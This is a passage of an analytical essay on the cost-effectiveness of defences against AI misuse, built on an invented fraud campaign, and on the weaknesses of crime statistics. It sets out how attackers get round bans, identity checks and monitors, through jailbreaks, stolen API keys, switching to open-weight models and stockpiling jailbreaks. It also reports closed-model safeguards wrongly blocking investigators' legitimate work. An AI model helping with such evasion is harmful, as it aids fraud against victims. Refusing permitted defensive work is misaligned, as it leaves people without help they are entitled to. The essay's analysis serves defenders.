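In the risk models, cheaper preparation should increase the number of attempts. The simulated experts gave this factor little weight because they thought other limits would keep the number down. If they are right, making preparation expensive again would prevent few attacks, but it would prevent many if money and labour limit attackers. Both could be true of different attackers, since the DeepMind study covers exceptionally damaging operations and the ransomware model covers small groups that use existing tools.

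The best control also depends on who is paying for it. A company can't stop criminals from writing malware on their own computers, but a model provider can refuse to help them. In the ransomware example, a provider's $1 million control had a return of 3.3. If 100,000 companies instead each spent $1,000 a year on better backups, and the chance that a victim pays fell from 30% to 20%, ransom payments would fall by a third, or $4.4 million. The backups would cost $100 million in total, so the return would be 0.04.

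The real return on backups would be higher, because they also reduce recovery costs and protect against accidents and other attacks. Backups would keep working if criminals switched to another model, but that switch could eliminate the provider's saving.

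## What happens to the ranking when attackers respond?

The ranking can change completely, because attackers can absorb the cost of a control, find a way around it or switch to another model. A control may cost a fraudster thousands of dollars without protecting any victims. Two controls that achieve nothing separately may also drive the fraudster away when used together.

### One fraud campaign, six sets of controls

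In a hypothetical example, a fraudster uses a jailbroken commercial model to send 100,000 messages a month. Twenty people lose $500 each, so the fraudster takes in $10,000. The fraudster pays $300 for a jailbreak, $100 for five accounts, $1,000 to run the model and $4,000 for other labour, leaving a profit of $4,600.

The same fraudster could use an open-weight model instead. Its messages are less convincing, so only 12 people fall for them, but the campaign costs $4,500 and makes a profit of $1,500. This profit is the fraudster's outside option, and the commercial model remains the better choice as long as its profit is higher.

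| Control | Cost with the commercial model | Profit with the commercial model | Profit with the open-weight model | Fraudster's choice | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,400 | $4,600 | $1,500 | Stay | 20 |
| Jailbreak costs ten times as much | $8,100 | $1,900 | $1,500 | Stay | 20 |
| Bans force the use of 100 accounts | $7,300 | $2,700 | $1,500 | Stay | 20 |
| Identity checks raise an account to $200 | $6,300 | $3,700 | $1,500 | Stay | 20 |
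| Bans and identity checks | $25,300 | −$15,300 | $1,500 | Switch | 12 |
| Banks and email providers halve the conversion rate | $5,400 | −$400 | −$1,500 | Stop | 0 |

The commercial model is worth $3,100 a month more to the fraudster than the open-weight one, so any control that adds less than $3,100 to the fraudster's monthly costs only reduces the profit. Of the provider's three controls, making the jailbreak more expensive reduces the profit most, but all three tie when ranked by victims saved because none of them saves any.

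Lowering the conversion rate, by contrast, saves victims even if the fraudster carries on. A 40% cut would leave a profit of $600, enough for the fraudster to stay, but only 12 people would lose money. The cut would save as many victims as bans and identity checks together.

### Controls that multiply

Bans determine how many accounts the fraudster needs, and identity checks determine what each account costs. Alone, bans add $1,900 to the fraudster's costs and identity checks add $900. Together, they raise the bill from $100 to $20,000, because the fraudster pays the higher price for every additional account. If the two increases were only added together, the total of $2,800 wouldn't be enough to force a switch.

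The fraudster stays as long as the accounts cost less than $3,200 a month. If each account costs $20, that limit is 160 accounts, so the provider has to ban one about every 625 messages to drive the fraudster away. If identity checks raise the price to $200, the limit falls to 16 accounts, and a ban about every 6,250 messages is enough. The provider then has ten times as many messages in which to gather evidence against each account.

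In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor that stores each user's most suspicious requests and evaluates them together. An attacker who keeps changing accounts can escape it, so they suggest that stricter identity or payment checks would also make this kind of monitoring more useful.

The fraudster's monthly spending on jailbreaks is the price of each one multiplied by the number the provider closes that month. If the provider closes each jailbreak after a week, the fraudster spends about $1,300 a month when jailbreaks cost $300 each and about $13,000 when they cost $3,000.

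*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) finds both multiplication and a threshold in a race to discover software flaws. The defender invests first, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. The attacker gives up when:

**m·μ ≥ v·r/c**

Here m is the rate at which the defender finds flaws, μ the rate at which they are repaired, v the value of a successful attack, r the productivity of the attacker's search, and c the cost of that search. If m·μ is a quarter of the threshold, the attacker has a 50% chance of success. Doubling either rate lowers that to 29%, and doubling both lowers it to zero.

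Progress below the threshold still helps in this model, unlike in the fraud campaign, because the attacker can search a little less instead of having to either search at full effort or stop. At first, though, the attacker searches harder to keep up as the defender finds flaws faster. For a given repair rate, the attacker's effort peaks when m·μ reaches a quarter of the threshold, so a rise in attacks doesn't prove that a defence is failing.

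The two controls stop multiplying the fraudster's costs if the fraudster can avoid either factor. Some sellers replace banned accounts for free, LB.ua reported, so a customer might still pay for only five. A stolen API key avoids the identity check because its owner has already passed it. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes a hacking tool whose buyers supply stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys. If such keys cost $20 and last as long as ordinary accounts, adding identity checks to bans doesn't reduce the fraudster's $2,700 profit.

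Effective controls also create a market for ways to bypass them. Each fraudster would gain up to $3,100 a month if their costs fell back to the old level, so 100 of them might together pay up to $310,000 a month for a method. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026) finds a similar effect in a model of attacks on mobile networks. Better defences reduce the number of attackers who can make a profit, but can increase the reward for a capable attacker who finds a new route.

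Defenders therefore need some margin. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) uses its title phrase to describe how each dollar of defence achieves less as attackers adapt. Bans and identity checks leave a fairly wide margin in this example, since the fraudster returns only after learning to work with fewer than 16 accounts instead of 100, or finding a seller who charges less than $32.

### When a lower success rate deters nobody

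A defender can make attacks fail more often instead of raising the attacker's costs. Hu (2025) shows in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* why this may not deter anyone. In Hu's model, two rival websites can manipulate the results of a search engine that uses a language model. If neither attacks, they share the market equally. If only one succeeds, it takes the whole market. If both succeed, the results get worse and the market shrinks. Once either site has attacked, both attack in every later period.

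Under these rules, attacking pays when:

**(1 − δ)p − δ(1 − β)p² > 2c**

Here p is the success rate, c is the cost of an attack as a share of the market's value, δ is the weight a site gives to next period's income compared with this period's, and β is the share of the market's value that remains if both attacks succeed. If δ is 0.6, β is 0.4 and c is 2%, attacking is profitable at any success rate between 11% and 100%, and most profitable at 56%.

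If the sites can choose how strong an attack to build at that cost, a defence that caps the success rate at 60% changes nothing, because they would choose an attack that succeeds 56% of the time anyway. The defender has to lower the cap to 11% before the sites stop attacking. If attacks are free, the sites will keep attacking under any cap above zero.

Hu also finds that a lower success rate can encourage attacks. In this example, sites gain from attacks that succeed 56% of the time but gain nothing overall from attacks that always succeed, because they then ruin the market for each other. This probably doesn't apply to fraudsters who write to different people and don't reduce each other's profits.

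The finding about cheap attempts applies to attackers like the invented fraudster, who spends 5.4 cents per message and needs 11 victims to break even. If a model did most of the labour and cut its cost from $4,000 to $400, the fraudster would need only four. Halving the conversion rate would then spare ten people but still leave a profit of $3,200, so the fraudster would continue.

In Hu's model, raising the cost of an attack always makes restraint easier to sustain. Hu recommends penalties that apply whether or not the attack succeeds. Banning accounts for failed jailbreak attempts would be one such penalty.

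### Attackers who save their best jailbreaks

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that some groups may be saving jailbreaks for a better model. Making jailbreaks more expensive to find doesn't affect a group that is already saving one. Saving a jailbreak also protects it, because using it makes it easier to discover. After the 13-month wait calculated earlier, a jailbreak with a half-life of a year has a 47% chance of still working, but is worth four times as much if it does, so waiting raises its expected value by about 90%.

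That argument is much stronger for a group planning one valuable operation than for a fraudster. The invented fraudster earns $3,100 more a month with a working jailbreak than with the open-weight model, so waiting 13 months would cost the fraudster about $40,000. Providers should therefore see far more of the jailbreaks fraudsters use than of those spies save.

The post compares this with stockpiling zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. It cites an estimate that half of them survive for about five years. Jailbreaks probably don't last that long, because companies keep replacing their models. Under the post's formula, an attacker whose jailbreak had a five-year half-life would wait almost seven years to use it, and it would have to work on every new model until then.

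The post calls stockpiling by well-funded groups "reasonably likely" but documents no case. It also suggests that some skilled attackers haven't started looking for jailbreaks because current models are too weak for their purposes. Account bans and payment controls don't depend on jailbreaks being hard to find, so they should remain more effective against such groups than jailbreak defences.

### How much can one provider prevent?

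A provider acting alone can prevent only the harm that its model adds. Brown and colleagues define this as misuse uplift:

**uplift = r_attack − r_weak**

Here r_attack is the share of harmful tasks an attacker completes with the guarded model, and r_weak is the share completed with a weaker, unguarded one. In the fraud campaign, the equivalent is 20 − 12 = 8 victims, so perfect safeguards on the commercial model would still leave 12 victims.

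The uplift can disappear as open-weight models improve. Brown and colleagues tested attackers on 50 hard multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. An attacker using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, did no better than chance without help but got about half the questions right with GPT-5's help. With the larger Qwen2.5-72B, the attacker scored 68% alone and 78% with GPT-5. With Qwen3-235B, the attacker scored 73% with or without GPT-5.

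That zero is probably too low. Brown and colleagues kept only questions on which three strong models, including a Qwen3 model, gave the same answer, so the test favoured questions that Qwen3 could answer. They also point out that a commercial service can help an attacker who already has an equally good model, for example by producing 100 tokens per second when the attacker's own computer produces one.

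Timm and colleagues warn that the best alternative may also be another company's model. Suppose a rival sells an equally good model with the original, weaker controls. The fraudster can earn $4,600 there, so the first provider's bans and identity checks save nobody. If the rival adopts the same controls, the fraudster uses the open-weight model instead, which spares eight people.

There is some evidence from underground forums that attackers are moving to other models. The security company Bitsight studied 16 forums between February and August 2026 and found that mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply, Help Net Security reports. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums now rank models by how readily they comply. One reseller offered GLM for about five cents per million input tokens, compared with $1.12 from the official service, so the outside option is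 getting cheaper too.

But discussion of jailbreaks also grew by about three-quarters, which suggests that many attackers still want the guarded models, although Bitsight counted posts rather than attacks. Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026) reports that a 293-day study by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys found hundreds of cases in which someone had removed an open-weight model's safeguards. The researchers could read the system prompts of about a quarter of the models they observed, and judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harm.

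OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. The 2025 report of the same title describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models.

Attackers can undo much of what bans and identity checks achieve by splitting their messages between models. Suppose the fraudster uses the open-weight model for most messages and the commercial one for only 2,000, sent to the most promising targets. The campaign catches 16 victims, and splitting the messages adds $800 in labour. Two accounts are enough, so the campaign costs $6,000 and makes $2,000 in profit, more than it would with the open-weight model alone. The controls save four people instead of eight.

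A more expensive jailbreak would prevent this, because the fraudster has to pay the full $3,000 however few messages go through the commercial model. By contrast, the fraudster could avoid most of a per-message cost by sending fewer messages through that model.

### Is it worth driving attackers elsewhere?

Driving a fraudster to a worse model still reduces harm, and the move may take time. Some fraudsters may also give up. These are the possible effects of bans and identity checks over the first year, assuming that nobody mixes models:

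| What happens | Average victims per fraudster | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 240 | |
| All fraudsters switch at once | 144 | 40% |
| All fraudsters switch, but lose three months | 108 | 55% |
| Half stop, and half switch after losing three months | 54 | 78% |

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives some reason to expect that not everyone will switch. It says that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, but that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove them. The main concern it identifies is highly motivated attackers.

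Commey (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, which models a company's decision about whether to release an AI model's weights. Withholding the weights delays only people who have no adequate substitute. Opportunists usually have none, while a state or an organised criminal group may be able to steal one, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model.

Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model behind a controlled service was the best policy in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse was lowest, and in 38.2% when it was highest. Releasing the weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of all combinations, compared with 6.8% for releasing them with minimal restrictions, even though Commey assumed that sophisticated attackers could remove the safeguards. These percentages aren't probabilities, because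 Commey chose the ranges of assumptions, but they show that a safeguard can be worth having even if it stops only less capable attackers.

In the same model, restricting access can backfire. If a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, withholding the language model deprives defenders of a tool without hindering the state. Restriction is then justified only if the benefit of preventing other misuse outweighs the loss to defenders.

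### What the controls cost honest users

The list changes again once it includes the cost of each control. Suppose 100 fraudsters each run the invented campaign, so victims lose $1 million a month, and the provider has a million honest customers. The monthly costs, also invented, are:

- Bans cost $50,000 to run. The provider also bans 600 honest customers by mistake, at a cost of $50 each, or $30,000.
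- Identity checks cost $30,000 to run. Another 12,000 customers leave rather than show a passport and lose $20 of value each, or $240,000.
- Making jailbreaks ten times as expensive costs $150,000, and refusing harmless requests costs honest customers $10,000.
- Halving the conversion rate costs banks and email providers $300,000, and delayed payments and lost emails cost honest users $100,000. A 30% cut costs $200,000 and $50,000.

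The provider's three controls each have a return of zero on their own. These are the returns on the combinations that change what the fraudsters do, and on halving the conversion rate:

| Controls | Running cost | Cost to honest users | Loss prevented | Return on running cost | Return on total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans and identity checks | $80,000 | $270,000 | $400,000 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
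| Bans and a 30% cut in conversion | $250,000 | $80,000 | $1,000,000 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Half the conversion rate | $300,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Bans and more expensive jailbreaks | $200,000 | $40,000 | $400,000 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Bans and identity checks fall from first place to last when the defender accounts for their effect on honest users. If the fraudsters mix models, these two controls together prevent only $200,000 of losses and cost more than they save.

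Combining bans with a 30% cut in conversion is now the best choice, because it makes both models unprofitable for the fraudster. The cut alone leaves the fraudster a profit of $1,600 with the commercial model and a loss of $300 with the open-weight one. Adding the bans turns the $1,600 profit into a loss, also of $300. But the banks, email providers and model provider would have to work together, and most of the benefit would go to people who may not be customers of any of them.

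The ranking also depends on how many fraudsters switch to an open-weight model. If half of those the provider drives away give up instead, bans and more expensive jailbreaks prevent $700,000 of losses. The return on these controls rises to 2.9, which puts them ahead of halving the conversion rate.

The number of mistaken bans may be the most important assumption. When Brown and colleagues set their monitor to catch 90% of attackers, only 13–19% of its flags were correct. (Their table lists the other 81–87% as the "false positive rate", which normally means the share of honest users flagged.) At that rate, a provider that banned 10,000 of the fraudsters' accounts would also ban between 43,000 and 67,000 honest customers. At $50 per mistaken ban, this would cost at least $2.1 million, more than twice the fraud the bans were meant to stop. The monitor used older Llama models, and a better one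 should make fewer mistakes.

Making jailbreaks harder to find may also become more expensive. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites some evidence that getting past safeguards is becoming cheaper compared with developing and maintaining them. If so, spending the $150,000 in the example might raise the price of a jailbreak less than tenfold.

Some of the honest users affected are defenders. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the safeguards on advanced closed models such as Claude misclassified the investigators' work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a similar problem in academic publishing, where sophisticated users may adapt to a control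 while ordinary users are still harmed by its mistakes.

A provider could inconvenience fewer honest customers by checking identity only for accounts that look suspicious. But a fraudster asked for identification could abandon the account and buy another for $20, so the check would have the same effect as a ban. To make each new account cost $200, the provider has to check everyone at sign-up.

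## How far can the numbers be trusted?

A dollar estimate of an attacker's return could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A comparison between two controls can be much more reliable, but only if the same errors affect both. Prices are the best-measured inputs, because researchers can look them up or pay them. Researchers mostly have to guess how many attackers there are, how often they fail and what they would do without the model.

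### How each input goes wrong

| Input | Where the figure comes from | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a jailbreak | Researchers' own tests | Too high for experts and for attackers who share jailbreaks, too low for beginners |
| Price of an account | Sellers' advertisements | Too low, because some sellers deliver nothing |
| Conversion rate | Experiments with volunteers, or marketing figures | Could be either way |
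| Net take per victim | Victims' reports of their losses | Too high, because the attacker keeps only part of the loss |
| Number of attackers | Bans and arrests | Too low |
| Share of campaigns that fail | Hardly any records | Too low, which makes returns look too high |
| What attackers would do without the model | Expert judgement | Could be either way |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. These reports are good evidence that a type of misuse exists but poor evidence of how common it is. A provider that bans 1,000 fraudsters had 2,000 in total if it caught half of its fraudsters, and 20,000 if it caught 5%. When the number of bans doubles, either misuse or detection may have doubled. The people a provider catches are probably also less careful than those it misses, so it may underestimate how well attackers evade its controls.

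A provider also sees only what happens on its own service, so OpenAI can't tell from its logs how many videos the Russian influence operation made with other companies' models.

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database depend largely on news coverage, which favours unusual cases. They will probably include a fake video of a famous person but may omit a thousand routine phishing campaigns.

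Missing data on failed attacks matters most for estimates of return. Suppose 100 fraudsters each spend $1,000. Five of them take $10,000 each and the rest take nothing. Anyone who studies only the five successes will calculate a return of 900%, but the whole group spent $100,000 to take $50,000, a return of −50%. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* had this problem with data on hacking. Attackers rarely reveal their costs or how many attempts they make, and what they do publish is usually about successes. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

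### What the FBI counts

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if it mentions AI at all, so the count of these complaints can include scams that didn't use AI, such as a fake investment in an AI company.

Complaints that mentioned AI account for only about 7% of investment fraud losses. The FBI says this demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the share would also be low if most of the scammers hadn't used AI.

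The FBI's breakdown by crime also helps explain why the average loss was almost twice as high in AI-related complaints:

| Type of complaint | Complaints | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud, AI mentioned | 4,356 | $145,100 |
| Investment fraud, AI not mentioned | 68,628 | $116,800 |
| Other crimes, AI mentioned | 18,008 | $14,500 |
| Other crimes, AI not mentioned | 917,605 | $13,000 |

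Among investment fraud complaints, losses are only 24% higher in those that mention AI than in those that don't. For other crimes, the difference is 11%. About two-thirds of the overall gap arises because investment fraud makes up a larger share of the complaints that mention AI. Even the 24% difference may not be an effect of AI. People who lose more may investigate more thoroughly and write longer complaints, which would make them more likely to mention AI.

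The ransomware figures are much less reliable. The FBI recorded 3,611 complaints and $32.3 million in losses, or about $9,000 per complaint. It warns that this total is "artificially low" because it normally leaves out lost business, wages and repairs, and some victims give no figure. In the ransomware model described earlier, an assumed 30% of victims pay about $100,000, an average of $30,000 per victim before recovery costs. Only 16 ransomware complaints mentioned AI, and their recorded losses were zero, so a defender who took the figures literally would spend nothing on defending against AI-assisted ransomware.

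Trends can mislead too. Phishing complaints from people over 60 rose about seventeenfold in two years, from 2,856 in 2023 to 23,252 in 2024 and 48,064 in 2025. The FBI gives no cause, but the rise looks more like a change in how people file complaints or how the FBI sorts them than an effect of language models. If language models were helping scammers write better phishing emails, they should also help with business email compromise, in which a scammer typically poses as an executive or supplier. This age group's complaints about that crime rose by only 48% over the same period.

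Many victims never file a complaint. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online crime in 2025, more than seven times the FBI's total, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Its estimates of $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud and $80.7 billion for cryptocurrency losses are also about 7.1 times the FBI's figures, so the federation seems to have used one multiplier for everything. Reporting rates probably differ between crimes, since a victim of a romance scam may be more embarrassed than someone whose card details were stolen.

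Other official figures are only a limited check on the FBI's estimate. AARP, an American organisation for older people, cites a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) figure of $7.9 billion in investment scam losses, close to the FBI's $8.6 billion. But both agencies rely on victims to report their losses, so they could be missing the same people.

### When one answer adds $10 billion

Complaint totals add up individual reports, but a survey multiplies each answer by the number of people it represents, so a false answer can distort it much more. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of a survey of 1,000 people from a population of 200 million. Each respondent represents 200,000 people, so one person who falsely claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the estimate. The same claim would add $50,000 to the FBI's total.

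These errors mostly push estimates up, because respondents can exaggerate a loss but can't report one below zero. The FTC's published estimates of identity theft losses were $47 billion for 2004, $15.6 billion for 2006 and $54 billion for 2008. In the 2006 survey, the FTC discarded two of about 5,000 answers. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion, raising the estimate to $52.9 billion. The apparent drop in 2006 could therefore be due entirely to discarding those two answers.

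The useful part of a sample can also be tiny. One company surveyed 4,000 people and found that 4.25% had suffered identity theft, 1.7% of them through phishing, which is about three people. If 1% of the population are victims of some crime and another 1% invent losses, half of the people who claim losses are not victims. If real victims of a rare crime are five times as likely as everyone else to answer a survey, the survey will overstate their share of the population about fivefold.

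Florêncio and Herley recommend comparing the mean loss with the median, the middle victim's loss. In a 2007 phishing survey by the research company Gartner, the mean was $857 and the median $200. A gap that large means most of the total comes from a few answers, and Florêncio and Herley would ignore any survey that doesn't disclose the size of the gap. Estimates of attackers' income have the same weakness. In the smart contract tests, two of the 19 flaws accounted for 92% of the money.

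Public estimates of the size of cybercrime, made within about two years of each other, ranged from $560 million to $1 trillion. Florêncio and Herley quote earlier researchers who warned that the security vendors and law enforcement agencies that collect many of these figures have an interest in over- or under-reporting. A vendor usually benefits from a large figure. The figure may still be right, but a defender should find out how many cases it covers and how the vendor chose them.

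### Do laboratory results predict real attacks?

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that testing what a model can do reveals only part of the risk, because criminals also have to adopt the model. They are more likely to do so if it cuts their costs, lets them reach more victims, requires little skill or helps them avoid detection. The harm then depends on who adopts it and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible or brings in new attackers.

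Phishing seems to meet most of the conditions for adoption, but the FBI saw no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a nonprofit that tracks attacks, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom's free domain name programme. Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that writing the emails probably wasn't what limited phishers.

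This evidence is useful to a defender because it comes from real attacks. Taking away free domains seems to have affected phishing more than giving everyone access to language models did. But the evidence doesn't prove that language models are unimportant, since criminals may have adopted them slowly, and a count of attacks doesn't measure how many succeeded.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also compare this with research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. A 2013 paper on the subject has more than 18,000 citations, but they knew of no documented case of criminals using the technique in its standard form to cause harm in a real system.

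Evidence from 2026 shows that criminals now steal and resell access to language models on a large scale, so adoption is no longer in doubt. Its effect on crime is much less clear. In the FBI's figures for 2025, 6% of investment fraud complaints mentioned AI, compared with 0.4% of phishing complaints. Neither percentage measures how many of those crimes would have failed, or never happened, without a model. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar criminals with and without access, which is hard to arrange.

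### How errors compound

Suppose four inputs multiply to give an estimate of $10,000, and each could be three times too high or three times too low. If all four were wrong by that much in the same direction, the result would be out by a factor of 3⁴, or 81. Independent errors partly cancel, so this is unlikely. If the inputs are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the combined factor is:

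**K = k^√n**

Here k is the uncertainty factor for each input and n is the number of inputs. Multiplying the inputs adds their logarithms, and independent errors in a sum grow with the square root of the number of terms. With four inputs, K is 3^√4, or 9:

| Uncertain inputs | Combined factor | Range around $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | $3,300 to $30,000 |
| 2 | 4.7 | $2,100 to $47,000 |
| 3 | 6.7 | $1,500 to $67,000 |
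| 4 | 9 | $1,100 to $90,000 |

Measuring one of the four inputs perfectly reduces the uncertainty in the result only from a factor of 9 to a factor of 6.7. The nine cyber risk models have the same problem, because no single input explains most of the uncertainty in their totals.

The average of the possible values is also higher than $10,000, because the high values are much further from the middle than the low ones. If each factor of three describes a 90% range, the average is about $24,400. A defender who wants the expected loss should use the average.

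The square root applies only if the errors are independent. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the average loss all come from the same police records, unreported crimes could make all three too low. The uncertainty would then be closer to the factor of 81.

### When a ranking survives

The ranking of two controls can be right even when the estimated return on each is badly wrong. Suppose each control costs $50,000, and one prevents 40% of fraud losses while the other prevents 20%. The first has twice the return whether the losses are $100,000 or $10 million, because both returns are proportional to the losses. But the defender needs to know the losses to decide whether to buy either control. At $100,000, the controls prevent only $0.80 and $0.40 of losses per dollar spent, so neither pays for itself.

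This protection disappears when the controls act on different inputs. The return on an identity check may depend on the price of forged documents, while the return on a spam filter depends on how many people click. Suppose one control appears to have twice the return of another, and each estimate multiplies four inputs that are uncertain by a factor of three (again as a 90% range):

| Inputs the two controls share | Uncertainty in the ratio of their returns | Chance that the apparent winner is really better |
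|---|---|---|
| All four | None | 100% |
| Three | Factor of 4.7 | 77% |
| None | Factor of 22 | 64% |

If the controls share no inputs, a tenfold apparent advantage still leaves about a one-in-nine chance that the ranking is wrong.

Even small errors can change the ranking near a threshold. In the previous section's fraud campaign, the fraudster switches models once controls add $3,100 a month. If the real threshold could be anywhere from $1,000 to $9,300, bans that add $1,900 might save eight victims or none.

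### How far did the experts disagree?

Where data is missing, risk models rely on experts' estimates. For the ransomware model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about the chance that each step would succeed. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Part of the difference may be mathematical, because a probability can't exceed 100% but a number of attackers has no such limit.

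The researchers then checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. For each expert, they correlated the width of the ranges with the distance of the best guesses from the group average. The correlations varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts adjusted their confidence and others hardly did. This doesn't measure accuracy, because all nine could be wrong. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without it, and the expert seems to have ignored the baseline.

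The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, attempts per attacker and damage are each 55% lower, the total is about one-eleventh as large. In the results, the two groups' estimates of total uplift could differ by more than a factor of ten.

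The simulated experts also produced a reassuring result that is probably wrong. In their estimates, the AI of October 2025 reduced the harm from state espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. They did expect AI tools to cause attackers some trouble, but the researchers also blame the shape of the ranges. For quantities, the model calculates the mean as:

**mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6**

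Suppose the baseline for some quantity is most likely 100 but could be anywhere from 50 to 1,000, which gives a mean of 242. A simulated expert thinks AI will raise the most likely value to 120, but gives a range of only 80 to 160. The mean of that estimate is 120, so the model records a fall of about half even though the expert predicted an increase.

None of these estimates has been tested against real outcomes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* explains that there is too little data on harm caused by AI. It suggests a simple check for later, which is to review any model that predicts ten times as much damage if yearly losses hardly change. This works only for large effects on crimes that are counted separately. If AI doubled the $6.6 million in ransoms from the earlier example, it would add only 0.03% to the FBI's total for losses, which rose by 26% in 2025 anyway.

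### Getting better numbers

Defenders can start by reporting ranges. If the best estimate of a control's return is 3, but it could be wrong by a factor of nine either way, the control has about a 79% chance of paying for itself and a one-in-five chance of losing money. Readers given only the 3 would miss that risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* cites an approach by Wisakanto and colleagues that can be used when even a range would be too precise. It places estimates in bands that each span one or more orders of magnitude.

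A sensitivity test shows which inputs are worth measuring. The defender changes one input at a time and notes where the decision changes. For the document assistant described earlier, access control pays for itself if attacks happen at least once every ten years. A company that expects them between once a month and once every five years can buy the control without a more precise estimate. If its estimate ranges from once a year to once every 30 years, better data could change the decision.

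Black-market prices are useful because researchers can collect them every week, long before crime statistics appear. Regular test purchases would make the advertised prices more reliable.

Providers can estimate how many attackers they miss by comparing two detection methods. Suppose one method finds 400 attackers, another finds 300, and 60 are on both lists. The second method found 15% of the attackers on the first list. If the methods work independently, its 300 are about 15% of all attackers, so there are about 2,000 in total. If both methods tend to catch the same careless attackers, the real number is higher.

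Sharing data would help companies estimate the conversion rate, which none of them can measure alone. A model provider knows which accounts wrote fraudulent messages, an email company knows how many it delivered, and a bank knows which customers lost money. If they matched cases by the web address in the message, they might find that 50,000 delivered messages led to 20 reported losses. The conversion rate would then be at least 0.04%, based on real victims instead of marketing figures. The companies would need rules to protect customers' privacy, but they could share totals for each campaign without sharing the messages.

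Finally, a defender can measure what happens after introducing a control. A provider might require identity checks for a random half of new customers. Suppose each half would contain 100 fraud campaigns without the checks, but the provider finds 60 in the checked half and 140 in the other. Total fraud is unchanged, because 40 campaigns moved to accounts without checks, yet comparing the halves would make the checks appear to cut fraud by 57%. The provider therefore has to track the total too, and ideally fraud on rival services.

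The provider can then combine the result with its earlier estimate. Suppose it predicted a return of 3, uncertain by a factor of nine, and a trial that accounts for such moves gives 1.2, uncertain by a factor of two. The standard method is to average the logarithms of the two returns, weighting each by one over the square of the logarithm of its uncertainty factor. The trial then gets about ten times the weight of the prediction, and the revised return is 1.3, uncertain by a factor of 1.9.
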